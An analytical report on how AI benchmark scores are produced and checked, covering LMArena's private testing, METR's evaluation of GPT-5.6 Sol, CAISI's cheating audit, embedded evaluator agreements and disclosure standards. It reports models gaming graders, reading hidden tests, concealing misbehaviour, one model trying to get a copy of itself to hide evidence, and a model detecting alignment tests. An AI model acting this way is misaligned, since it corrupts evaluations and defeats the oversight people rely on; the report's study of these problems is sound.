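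Cohere's tests provide a little evidence about real variants. It submitted two versions of a model called Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Given their confidence intervals, the true difference could be from about 7 to 75 points. Cohere also submitted two identical copies of a smaller model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four models between them. The 17-point gap is within the expected noise, as LMArena says, but a vendor that can withhold the lower score benefits from that noise.

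When variants differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 21 points, and the best of 27 scores about 42 points above the average variant. Real differences account for 20²/21², or about 91%, of the variance and the same share of the lead. The table compares this case with one in which all variants are equal. Its last two rows show the winner's expected lead if it gets new votes after selection.

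| Winner's lead over the average variant | Equal variants | Variants that differ |
|---|---|---|
| In the first test | 13 points | 42 points |
| Part due to luck | 13 points | 4 points |
| Part due to real quality | 0 points | 38 points |
| After a new test, using only fresh votes | 0 points | 38 points |
| After adding 2,000 fresh votes to the original 3,000 | 8 points | 40 points |

Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as bias and stress that most of it remains however many votes the site collects. LMArena counts the real part as a benefit, because testing helped the vendor find a model that people prefer. If the vendor releases that model, LMArena's description is more accurate. But a rival that submits only one variant cannot use the site to find its best, so the leaderboard may rank it lower even if its models are better on average. Voters' preferences in a short chat may also differ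 from customers' needs.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, as reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. It was optimised for conversation and was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

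LMArena responded on 8 April that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to suit human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the votes and added the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that this version was in 32nd place by 12 April. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

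The fall of 30 places may overstate the difference, because many models had nearly equal ratings. Meta had also labelled the entry "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Meta told journalists that it experiments with many versions.

A score is useful to developers only if it belongs to the model they will get, and the name "Llama 4 Maverick" referred to two models. Developers who chose Maverick because of its second place received a model with a much lower rating. The experimental version's rating may have been accurate, but it applied to a model that the public could not download, so more votes for it would not have solved the problem.

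### LMArena's defence and the rules in 2026

There are good reasons to test models before release. Vendors usually develop several candidates that do well on different tasks, and users' votes can help them choose one. Anonymous labels prevent a famous name from influencing voters and let a vendor keep an unfinished product confidential. Singh and colleagues accept private testing if the site limits it and publishes every score. LMArena defended the practice more broadly. The Decoder quotes the company as saying that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing".

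LMArena denied favouring large vendors. It said its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any vendor could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It also said Cohere had tested nine models before release in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. That comparison is weak evidence of equal access, because Cohere submitted private variants for Singh and colleagues' experiments and had never done so before. LMArena promised to "explicitly state" that every vendor may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

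In September 2025, LMArena began labeling the scores of models it had tested anonymously "preliminary" until they received enough fresh votes after release. It had originally planned to do this only when a vendor tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 fresh votes. The final rule covers every anonymously tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy dated 30 April, and a later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopt only some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations:

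| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score | Arena shares unreleased models' results privately, and vendors may withdraw them during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Vendors may test several, subject to the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | Arena sets no such quota |
| Favour comparisons that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
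| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also gives less weight to comparisons that appear often, which it says keeps ratings unbiased whatever the sampling rates. The weighting does not change how many prompts each vendor receives.

Arena's rules now address the Maverick problem. A vendor that makes a model available early on Arena and wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If Arena finds that the two differ, it removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena could detect only a large difference from votes alone. With 1,000 votes before release and 1,000 after, the two ratings would have to be about 30 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant.

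Leaderboard entries have also become more specific. Arena adds dates to some names to separate older versions from newer ones, and marks some coding entries "codex-harness" to show that the model ran in OpenAI's own scaffold.

A vendor can still test many variants, see the results and release only the winner. Fresh votes reduce the part of the winner's lead that comes from luck, but the rules do not require Arena to publish how many variants the vendor tried. Arena says anyone can audit the leaderboard with its published code and data. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues praise that openness but warn that selective reporting can still skew the rankings. In 2025, Singh and colleagues found that LMArena had removed private tests from the votes it released. If Arena still does so, an auditor can check the winner's rating but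 cannot count the losing variants.

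## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and the terms of outside access

An outsider who wants to test a model before its release or read its private reasoning needs the vendor's permission, and the vendor can attach conditions. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on such terms. METR estimated the length of task Sol could complete at either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which Sol had cheated.

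### What OpenAI supplied and what it required

OpenAI gave METR API access to the final version of Sol and to a "railfree" version, a name that suggests OpenAI had removed some safeguards. Such a version is useful because a model that refuses a task fails it, even if it could do it. METR also received Sol's raw reasoning and a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of how AI agents might misbehave inside four AI companies.

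A model's raw reasoning can reveal what its answers do not. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, another evaluator, led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause it to lose abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the control samples.

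In return, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says both sides understood informally that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. METR was free to publish anything that relied only on information that is now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

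The published post supports METR's account of the review, since it includes findings that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold, and Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. However, readers see only the posts that a vendor approves, so one approved post is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a conclusion that threatened a launch.

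### The 50% time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it typically takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the agent on a suite of software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. A simple curve of this kind is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k),

where *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is 11.3 hours and *k* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 2.8 hours and on 20% of those that take 45 hours. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself works, and an agent often fails at tasks of that length.

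METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some of its attempts, Sol uncovered information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
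| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None published |

At 40 hours a week, these estimates range from a day and a half of work to almost seven weeks. The interval for discarded attempts extends to more than five years.

An invented example shows how one decision can have such a large effect. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 8-hour tasks, of which it solves six honestly, cheats on one and fails three. It also makes ten attempts at 32-hour tasks, solving two honestly, cheating on four and failing four. The curve has two unknowns, *H* and *k*, so it passes exactly through the two success rates:

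| Treatment of cheating | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 32-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 60% | 20% | 11 hours |
| Discarded | 67% | 33% | 16 hours |
| Counts as success | 70% | 60% | 114 hours |

In the bottom row, the agent passes more than half of even the longest tasks, so the 50% point lies beyond the data. Its position depends on the slope between two similar success rates. If one of the four cheating attempts on the longer tasks had been an ordinary failure, the success rate on those tasks would be 50% and the horizon would drop from 114 hours to 32. METR's figure of more than 270 hours has the same weakness, because it is far beyond the range where METR trusts its task suite.

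Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. It can also bias the estimate, because an agent may be more likely to cheat when it cannot find an honest solution. The discarded attempts would then be mostly ones it would have failed.

Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. But 11.3 hours is not a safe minimum, because METR could only penalise the cheating it detected, and any it missed still counts as success.

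The best way to score a cheating attempt depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An employer who needs a working program gains nothing from an agent that fools the tests, so would count the attempt as a failure. Someone worried about what a model could do against its developer's wishes might count finding the exploit as a skill. METR published all three results and said none was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

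METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and was below the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's risk framework. Because its own measurement had failed, METR had to base these conclusions partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company whose model it was checking.

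Cheating had a smaller effect on METR's earlier test of GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, the first estimate of that model's time horizon was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 after people reviewed the successes and removed those that came from cheating. The estimated horizon nearly doubled from GPT-5.4 to Sol, from 6 hours to 11.3, if cheating gets no credit, and grew more than twentyfold if it gets full credit. Even the doubling is uncertain, because Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours includes 6.

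### How often models cheat

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, searched its old evaluation records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI define evaluation cheating as exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" in a way that makes the measurement less valid. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. NIST explains that validity depends on the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood it.

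CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, where the model gets information that reveals the answer (for instance, by finding it on the internet), from grader gaming, where the model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
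| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench (known software vulnerabilities) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These rates are lower bounds. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* explains that a language model searched the logs and people confirmed every successful case, but the search may have missed some. Failed attempts at cheating were much more common than successful ones.

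The averages also hide differences between models. CAISI checked five models on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks each and found five successes due to grader gaming, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. That is 0.2% of all the logs but 1% of o4-mini's. If o4-mini would otherwise have failed those tasks, grader gaming raised its score by one percentage point and left the other four models' scores unchanged. NIST points out that such differences make a comparison unfair because they penalise the models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions.

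CAISI's cheating rates seem too low to explain a time horizon that changes by a factor of more than 20. This may be partly because Sol is much newer than any model in CAISI's logs. NIST cites an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more, and some leading models cheated in most cases. Cheating also affects the two measures differently. Each SWE-bench task counts equally, so cheating on five of 498 tasks can add only one point, whereas a time horizon of many hours depends heavily on a few long tasks. METR did not publish a cheating rate for Sol, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly.

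CAISI recommends that evaluators review transcripts, close loopholes in their tasks and state the rules clearly in the prompt. It also wants evaluators to agree on what agents may do in each benchmark. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. Whoever writes those prompts can therefore affect the measured time horizon, even if the grader and the tasks stay the same.

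### OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators

OpenAI had published its guidance for outside evaluators in May, the month before METR's test. It matches the harness to the claim that an evaluation is supposed to support:

| Claim | Harness that OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup that a capable user would have |
| One model outperforms another | A shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget |
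| A model's safeguards withstand attack | A setup designed for the strongest credible attack within a stated budget |

The token budget can affect results as much as the software does. In a test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends reporting such a result as performance under that harness and budget, because it does not show the most the model can do. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts could still be dangerous if an attacker can afford 20 attempts.

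OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as a good use of a standard setup for comparing models. But METR also considered whether Sol had reached a dangerous level of ability. Under OpenAI's own guidance, a claim like that about one model's capability requires the strongest credible setup. A harness that is fair to every model may be too weak for that purpose, while results from a harness chosen to maximize Sol's performance may not be comparable with METR's results for earlier models.

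OpenAI asks evaluators testing its models' capabilities to use Codex as a "common floor", which means running at least a baseline in it. The main reason is to avoid under-elicitation, the concern OpenAI later raised about ARC-AGI-3. In OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness summarised long histories. Leaving out such a feature in a safety evaluation could make a dangerous model seem harmless. People who misuse a model can also run it in Codex, so an evaluator who tests only a bare interface may underestimate what they can do with it.

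A high score helps sales at a product launch, but a high score for a dangerous capability can oblige a vendor to add safeguards or delay a release. A company that wanted reassuring results would have reason to prefer a weak harness, so OpenAI's request that evaluators use a stronger one counts in its favour.

However, the request lets OpenAI influence the design of a test of its own product. OpenAI maintains Codex, writes its default instructions and wrote the setup guide. If prompts affect cheating, a new instruction in Codex could change the results of an outside evaluation without any change to the model. An evaluator with limited time before a release may also use it to get the vendor's setup working instead of developing its own.

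These objections are weaker as long as Codex is only a floor. An evaluator can run the model in both Codex and its own scaffold and publish both scores. If the Codex score is higher, the evaluator learns that its own scaffold understated the model's ability, and if it is lower, the evaluator can base its conclusion on the score from its own scaffold. OpenAI has much more influence over the result if evaluators treat the Codex score as sufficient.

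OpenAI also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different vendors. That is harder to justify, because a rival's model may be less well adapted to Codex than OpenAI's models are. A harness that no vendor in the comparison controls is a better choice for ranking models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Even with good elicitation, a test of a finished model misses much of what happens during its development. OpenAI had noticed and reported misbehaviour by Sol, including an attempt by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. This somewhat reassured METR, because it meant OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. But if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would not know whether it behaved better or had learned to avoid detection. METR says finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

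Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case. Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and some of the most serious risks may arise then. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot observe through an API.

In September 2026, Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published, out of concern for trade secrets.

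Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

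A METR report from 5 November shows how much redaction can matter even without a veto. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the report. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

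METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence. By contrast, METR's spring *Frontier Risk Report* stated that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it noted.

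### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each assessor has its own terms, and the table compares two sets with METR's arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Control over publication |
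|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | Sol through the API, its raw reasoning and some documents | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for a team of six | No veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and staff, for a team of six over four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
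| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations for six weeks | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

METR's agreement covers undesirable behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire studies how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

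The right to ask for a delay is reasonable because an attacker could exploit a weakness in a monitoring system if an evaluator described it before it was fixed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before findings are published. But a delay that lasts until after a product launch keeps the findings from customers while they are deciding whether to use the model.

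Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, prevent OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports the finding. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot.

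Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but a true account from an employee may never reach the public if no document supports it.

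Apollo also has limited freedom to hold such conversations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

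Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, so an outsider will be checking the vendor's harness. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

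If Transluce disagrees with a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can therefore appeal above the managers whose work it is assessing, but the final appeal is still within OpenAI's own governance.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may prove the most restrictive of these terms. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and Apollo argues for embedding evaluators on the grounds that serious problems can arise before release. If Transluce found its most worrying result in that model, it could tell the committee but would have to leave the result out of the public report.

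## What a score must disclose to be reproducible

Most readers have no access agreement with a vendor, so they can check a score only from what the evaluator publishes. The kind of check determines what the evaluator needs to publish.

### Three ways to check a score

Rerunning an evaluation requires the evaluator's code, the tasks, the answer key, the same container image and a model that the vendor still serves with the same settings. If the new score matches the old one to within noise, the evaluator reported what the software produces. The score may still be wrong, because a rerun repeats any mistake in the grader.

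Another team can instead write its own implementation without the original code, but the description of the test then has to specify every choice that affects the score. Matching scores are stronger evidence here, because two separate programs are unlikely to share the same bug. A mismatch is hard to interpret if the implementations differ in several ways at once, as the four versions of GPQA-Diamond did.

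Reviewers can check a stored run without running the model again by reading the transcripts, re-marking the final answers and recalculating the score. They need the complete logs, the grader and the answer key. This takes little compute and works even after the vendor has withdrawn the model, but it cannot show whether the model would do as well on another run.

When one FrontierMath problem had a faulty grader, Epoch AI only had to regrade the models' stored answers. Regrading couldn't correct the scores on another problem, which was misstated, because the models had answered the wrong question.

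Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, publishes stored runs on its website. For one Terminal-Bench task, it lists Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code 2.1.123, with the tokens used and the cost. Three of the five attempts timed out, yet the score is 0.60, so at least one timed-out attempt must have passed the tests. Someone who saw only the score would not know that an attempt can time out and still pass.

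### What twelve benchmark papers left out

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) starts with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The reports used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon's work Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which score to cite. They then audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks of questions or short programs.

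Each paper received 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none in each of five fields, and its overall score was the average of the fields that applied.

| Field | Main requirements | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, number of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold, prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact container image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
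| Inference settings | Sampling method, attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or running time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Named categories, with counts | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified its container image by a digest, which is a code calculated from the image's contents. Several instead gave a tag, a name that the maintainers can later attach to a different image.

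In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures, leaving out the harness field, which applies only to agents, lowers the agent papers' average from 0.38 to 0.36. The field therefore raises the average, although they suggest it lowers it. The gap between the two groups comes mainly from cost and benchmark identity.

They also name several recurring failures. In harness drift, papers report scores on the same benchmark from different scaffolds without identifying the scaffolds precisely. In silent subsetting, a paper tests only some of the tasks without saying so, usually because the full set is too expensive (the original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks). In grader opacity, a paper describes the grader but doesn't give its version. Other papers leave out the token limit, or report accuracy without cost, so readers can't tell whether a result took one attempt or a thousand.

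One auditor scored the papers, and some of the decisions are debatable. The SWE-bench paper got half marks for inference settings and the AgentBench paper got full marks, although both used the most likely token at each step, made one attempt per task and did not name the software that ran their open models. Consistent marking would raise SWE-bench's total from 0.20 to 0.30 or lower AgentBench's from 0.70 to 0.60. The finding about container digests does not depend on such decisions. The audited papers introduced benchmarks, some of them years ago, so the averages are weak evidence of how vendors report scores today.

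The audit found omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore want the harness to record its settings automatically, and they supply patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source agent frameworks do so. Their checking program catches missing fields but can miss implausible values, such as a temperature of 999.

Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" for the same purpose. It covers the runtime environment, tools, context, retries and stopping rules, logs, checks on the model's output, and permissions. Unlike the audit's schema, the card covers how the harness summarises or retrieves old material, but it omits the model, sampling settings, task set and grader's version, which the schema includes. Neither covers memory and processor limits or the name of whoever ran the test.

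### A minimum list and one score from 2026

At a minimum, a report should disclose every detail that could change the score, or what the score means, without changing anything else in the report. The model's name alone is not enough. R&D World (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 88.0%. When a safety filter intervened, the task passed from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's score partly measures Opus 4.8.

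Reports should state the turn limit and any other budget a model was given, because these can change its score. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a test of recent browser vulnerabilities, against 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra. In a footnote, OpenAI called Sol's score an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit and gave 11.5% for a similar run that hit fewer limits.

The table checks Claude Fable 5.1's score of 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 against this list, using what Anthropic published about the test in its system card.

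| Field | What to state | Entry for Fable 5.1 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, run date, any fallback model | Final version; no run date or mention of a fallback | Partial |
| Scaffold and version | Name, release, changed instructions | Claude Code in "bare" mode; no release number | Partial |
| Context handling | Size limit, what the scaffold deletes or summarises | At most a million tokens; no method given | Partial |
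| Tools | List of tools, internet access | None given | Missing |
| Budget | Reasoning effort; token, step and time limits | Maximum effort; no limits given | Partial |
| Hardware limits | Processors, guaranteed memory, kill limit | None given | Missing |
| Task subset | Number of tasks and how the evaluator chose them | All 66 | Complete |
| Grader version | Release of the tests or grading code | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete |
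| Errors and retries | Number of failed runs and how they counted | None given | Missing |
| Number of runs | Attempts per task, method of averaging | 15 per task, averaged | Complete |
| Who ran the test | Evaluator and any sponsor | Anthropic, in-house | Complete |

Someone with this information could run a similar test but not the same one. They could guess some of the missing entries, for instance by assuming that Anthropic kept the benchmark's standard time limits, but if their score differed from the reported one, they couldn't tell whether a wrong guess was the cause.

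The model-version entry matters most for interpreting the score. Mythos 5.1's 5.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 could come from Fable's safeguards, from chance or from both. Anthropic does not say in its description of the test whether another model completed any of the tasks that the safeguards interrupted.

Anthropic has reported several of the other fields elsewhere. For an April 2026 score by Claude Mythos Preview, it disclosed a budget of a million tokens per task and a limit of 32,000 tokens per reply, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an online summary of results on that benchmark. It also stated that each container was guaranteed the recommended resources and could use up to three times as much. In the Fable 5.1 card itself, Anthropic states that it did not use compaction for Humanity's Last Exam, names the grader and lists the websites it blocked. Adding the same details for Terminal-Bench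 4.0 would probably take a few sentences.

The card also shows how to report a subset openly. On ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version, Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs did poorly on the hidden tests. It disclosed the exclusion and the reason, so readers can tell that the score covers only 166 tasks.

In a single general note to GPT-6 Astra's launch table, OpenAI says that the scores are the highest at any effort level and that it ran its own models either in its research environment or through its API. It does not specify which it used for each score, so a customer who gets a lower score cannot tell whether the environment caused the difference.

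### Four designs for reporting

Full disclosure makes a mismatch between two setups visible but does not remove it. An evaluator comparing models also has to decide which scaffolds to run them in. The table assumes six models and an illustrative cost of $25,000 per run, which is realistic for long tests, since Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each.

| Design | Question it answers | Runs | Cost |
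|---|---|---|---|
| One shared scaffold | Which model does best in this scaffold? | 6 | $150,000 |
| Each vendor's best scaffold | Which combination on offer does best? | 6 | $150,000 |
| Both | How much does each score change in the vendor's scaffold? | 12 | $300,000 |
| Every model in three scaffolds | How much do models, scaffolds and particular pairings contribute? | 18 | $450,000 |

Reporting both scores, as ARC Prize did for Astra, helps customers as well as researchers. But to show that a scaffold suits one model especially well, evaluators still need to test at least two models and two scaffolds, running every model in every scaffold.

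Testing every model in every scaffold can be cheap when the tasks are short. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 coding tasks, trying each combination twice. The 1,800 attempts cost $215.79, or about 12 cents each, and would have taken 84 hours if run one after another.

For grids like this, they recommend reporting a statistic called partial eta squared:

η² = SS_pair / (SS_pair + SS_error).

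SS_pair is the variation due to particular pairings of model and scaffold, and SS_error is the variation between repeated runs. The paper's run-by-run scores give about 0.92, so the pairings accounted for far more variation than reruns did. But both runs used the same 100 tasks, so this does not show that the pattern would hold on other tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also advise counting how often two models swap ranks when the scaffold changes, because a large pairing effect can leave every ranking unchanged. They found six reversals in nine comparisons. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt out of 200. An evaluator who cannot run many repeats should publish the size of each lead as well as the number of reversals.

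A partial grid costs less than a full one. The evaluator could run all six models in the shared scaffold, then only the top two in a second scaffold. That takes eight runs, or $200,000 at the same price, and tests the comparison readers are likely to care about most. It would miss a lower-ranked model that does much better in the second scaffold.

### Versioned changelogs

Evaluators also change their harnesses after publishing results. Epoch AI gives each version of its FrontierMath harness a number and publishes a dated list of changes:

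| Version | Date | Change | Earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.0 | 13 November 2025 | Ten times the token budget | Reran a selection of recent, strong models |
| 1.1.1 | 19 November 2025 | A run may finish even if 2% of its problems fail to complete | No change reported |
| 1.1.2 | 5 December 2025 | Updated Inspect, the underlying test software | No change reported |
| 1.1.3 | 22 January 2026 | Updated Inspect again | No change reported |
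| 1.1.4 | 23 January 2026 | Fixed one grader and two problem statements | Adjusted Tier 4 scores; left public-problem scores unchanged |

According to the list, readers should not compare a model tested only before November 2025 with one that had the larger budget. The version numbers alone are less informative, because the update to 1.1.4 changed several models' scores, while the two before it were routine.

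Epoch AI also publishes its full prompt, the versions of the mathematical software available to the model and notes on tests that went wrong. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. According to the notes, 21 problems were counted as wrong because the API kept failing after at least ten retries. Even if the model had solved all 21, it would have scored only about 17%. When xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, API errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, so its score could have been as high as 19%. Readers need the error counts to calculate these upper limits.

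The hosting company's API for DeepSeek-V3.2 failed so often that Epoch AI tested the model on a random sample of 100 problems and retried each until it finished. Epoch AI disclosed the sample and the resulting larger standard error.

Vendors can keep such lists too. Anthropic added a changelog to its system card for Claude Fable 5 two days after publishing it. The company had corrected figures in three sections that named Mythos instead of Fable, and had changed the reported effort level for Fable 5's best Vending-Bench result from maximum to high. Anyone trying to reproduce that result from the original card would have used the wrong setting.

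Result files also need version numbers. Gilda and Gilda revised their harness's output formats 13 times in five weeks, and warn that an analysis script can silently compare results from incompatible versions. They also propose giving each score an expiry date, after which readers should treat it as uncertain but not disproved. They concede that a team could rerun a test just to make its score look fresh.

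### Limits of disclosure

Even with a complete list, nobody can rerun a test on a model that the vendor has withdrawn. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after that model's launch. If Anthropic stops serving Fable 5.1, readers can check the 55.8% only from stored logs. A vendor may also point an existing model name at a new version without telling anyone. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the run date so that readers can compare it with the vendor's list of changes, but acknowledge that they can't make vendors publish one.

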